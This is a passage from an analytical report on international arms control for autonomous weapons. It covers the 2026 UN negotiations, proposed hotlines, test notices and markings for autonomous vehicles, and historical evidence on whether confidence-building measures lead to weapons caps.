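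About 100 countries favoured binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports. The most detailed account of the last night comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his judgement of the result is not neutral. In his account the text weakened in stages:

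1. The majority began with a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol.
2. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
3. Around two on Saturday morning, the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
4. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

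Løvold concludes that supporters of a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while conceding that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Her view has some merit, since every member, including Russia, has agreed to work on an instrument by a fixed date, though any one of them can stop it from becoming binding.

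Even the strongest version under discussion would probably not have set the kind of cap that the pairing argument needs. The talks concern which autonomous weapons to forbid and how people must control the rest, not how many a state may own, so negotiators have not had to decide what such a cap would count.

### Hotlines, test notices and markings

Proposed confidence-building measures for AI mostly adapt Cold War ones. One model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed to keep their ships and aircraft from harassing or colliding with each other. CNAS explains that autonomous vehicles might need a similar agreement because commanders may not know beforehand how the vehicles will act. A human captain in disputed waters can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas an autonomous vessel will follow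 its program even when the program no longer fits the situation.

**Incident hotlines** would let a government explain that a machine had malfunctioned before the other side retaliated. The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September could serve this purpose. But governments do not always use hotlines. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and did not acknowledge the accident for two days, although the two armies have a hotline. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. With AI, the owner may also not know why its system acted, and a government could pass off a deliberate attack as a fault.

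**Test notification** has a precedent in a 1988 agreement that required the United States and the Soviet Union to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. For AI, a state could announce the date and place of a trial of autonomous ships or a large swarm, the number of vehicles, and whether they would carry live weapons. A neighbour would be less likely to mistake the trial for an attack, and could watch some of it by satellite. Notification would help less with software that finds targets or flaws, because testing it alarms nobody and other states could not tell whether the owner had announced every test.

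**Marking** would use a light, a flag or a radio signal to show that a vehicle was steering itself. A captain who met a marked vessel that ignored radio calls would know not to take its silence as defiance. Unlike the markings that Vaynman and Volpe propose for their cartel, these would not have to prove that a state was keeping to a limit. Owners would gain from using them in peacetime and would presumably stop using them in a war.

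All three measures take little effort, and they could prevent a war that nobody wanted. They suit drones and ships that operate near a rival's forces, but they do almost nothing about the systems that seem most threatening to nuclear forces, which run in data centres and never encounter the other side's patrols.

### Do such measures lead to caps?

Optimists think these steps make larger commitments less risky, because governments that exchange information get used to each other's officials, agree on definitions and find out whether the other side keeps small promises. Sceptics reply that a declaration lets a government look responsible without giving anything up, and that once it has signed, the public loses interest and the pressure for a real limit falls. There is some historical support for both views.

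| Earlier measure | What followed |
|---|---|
| European agreement of 1986 on notice and inspection of exercises | The 1990 treaty capped tanks and other weapons |
| Argentine and Brazilian presidents' visits to each other's nuclear sites, 1987–88 | In 1991 both renounced nuclear explosives and accepted mutual inspections |
| Border measures between China, Russia and three Central Asian states, 1996 | In 1997 they capped troops within 100 kilometres of the border |
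| US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | No cap on the size of either fleet |
| Annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, from 1986 | Talks on inspections collapsed in 2001 |
| Indian and Pakistani lists of nuclear sites, exchanged yearly since 1992 | No cap, and both arsenals have grown |

The first three cases are encouraging, particularly the third, in which China accepted a numerical cap a year after agreeing to confidence-building measures. In the European case, practice might also have helped. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in 1987, so having foreigners on Soviet bases was no longer a new idea when negotiators began discussing tanks.

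But in all three cases, relations were improving for other reasons. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending, Argentina and Brazil had recently returned to civilian rule, and China was settling its borders with the former Soviet republics. The measures may have been as much a result of better relations as a cause of the caps. India and Pakistan have exchanged their lists through several crises, but their relations have not improved in the same way and the exchanges have not led to caps.

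The sceptics' best evidence is that governments have acted on their worry. In 2011 the United States backed a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that would have banned only older cluster munitions. It failed after about 50 states opposed it, many of them because they thought a weak rule would make newer cluster munitions seem acceptable and undermine the existing complete ban.

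A weak result does not always reduce the pressure for stronger limits, though. In 1996 members of the same convention agreed on modest restrictions on landmines. Canada and other disappointed governments took the issue elsewhere, and 122 states signed a complete ban in December 1997. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same now, through the General Assembly or outside the UN. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and a cap without them would not reassure Washington or Beijing about each other.

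On this record, a confidence-building measure is more likely to lead to a cap if it produces something a cap needs, such as agreed definitions, a first set of counts or experience of inspections. The Political Declaration and the Shenzhen understanding produce none of these. An incident hotline would help a little, because each call would give both sides a case to discuss. The United States and China could get further by exchanging yearly counts of their large autonomous ships and aircraft and letting each other watch one trial a year. Neither would have to limit how many it built, but they would first have to agree on which machines to count.
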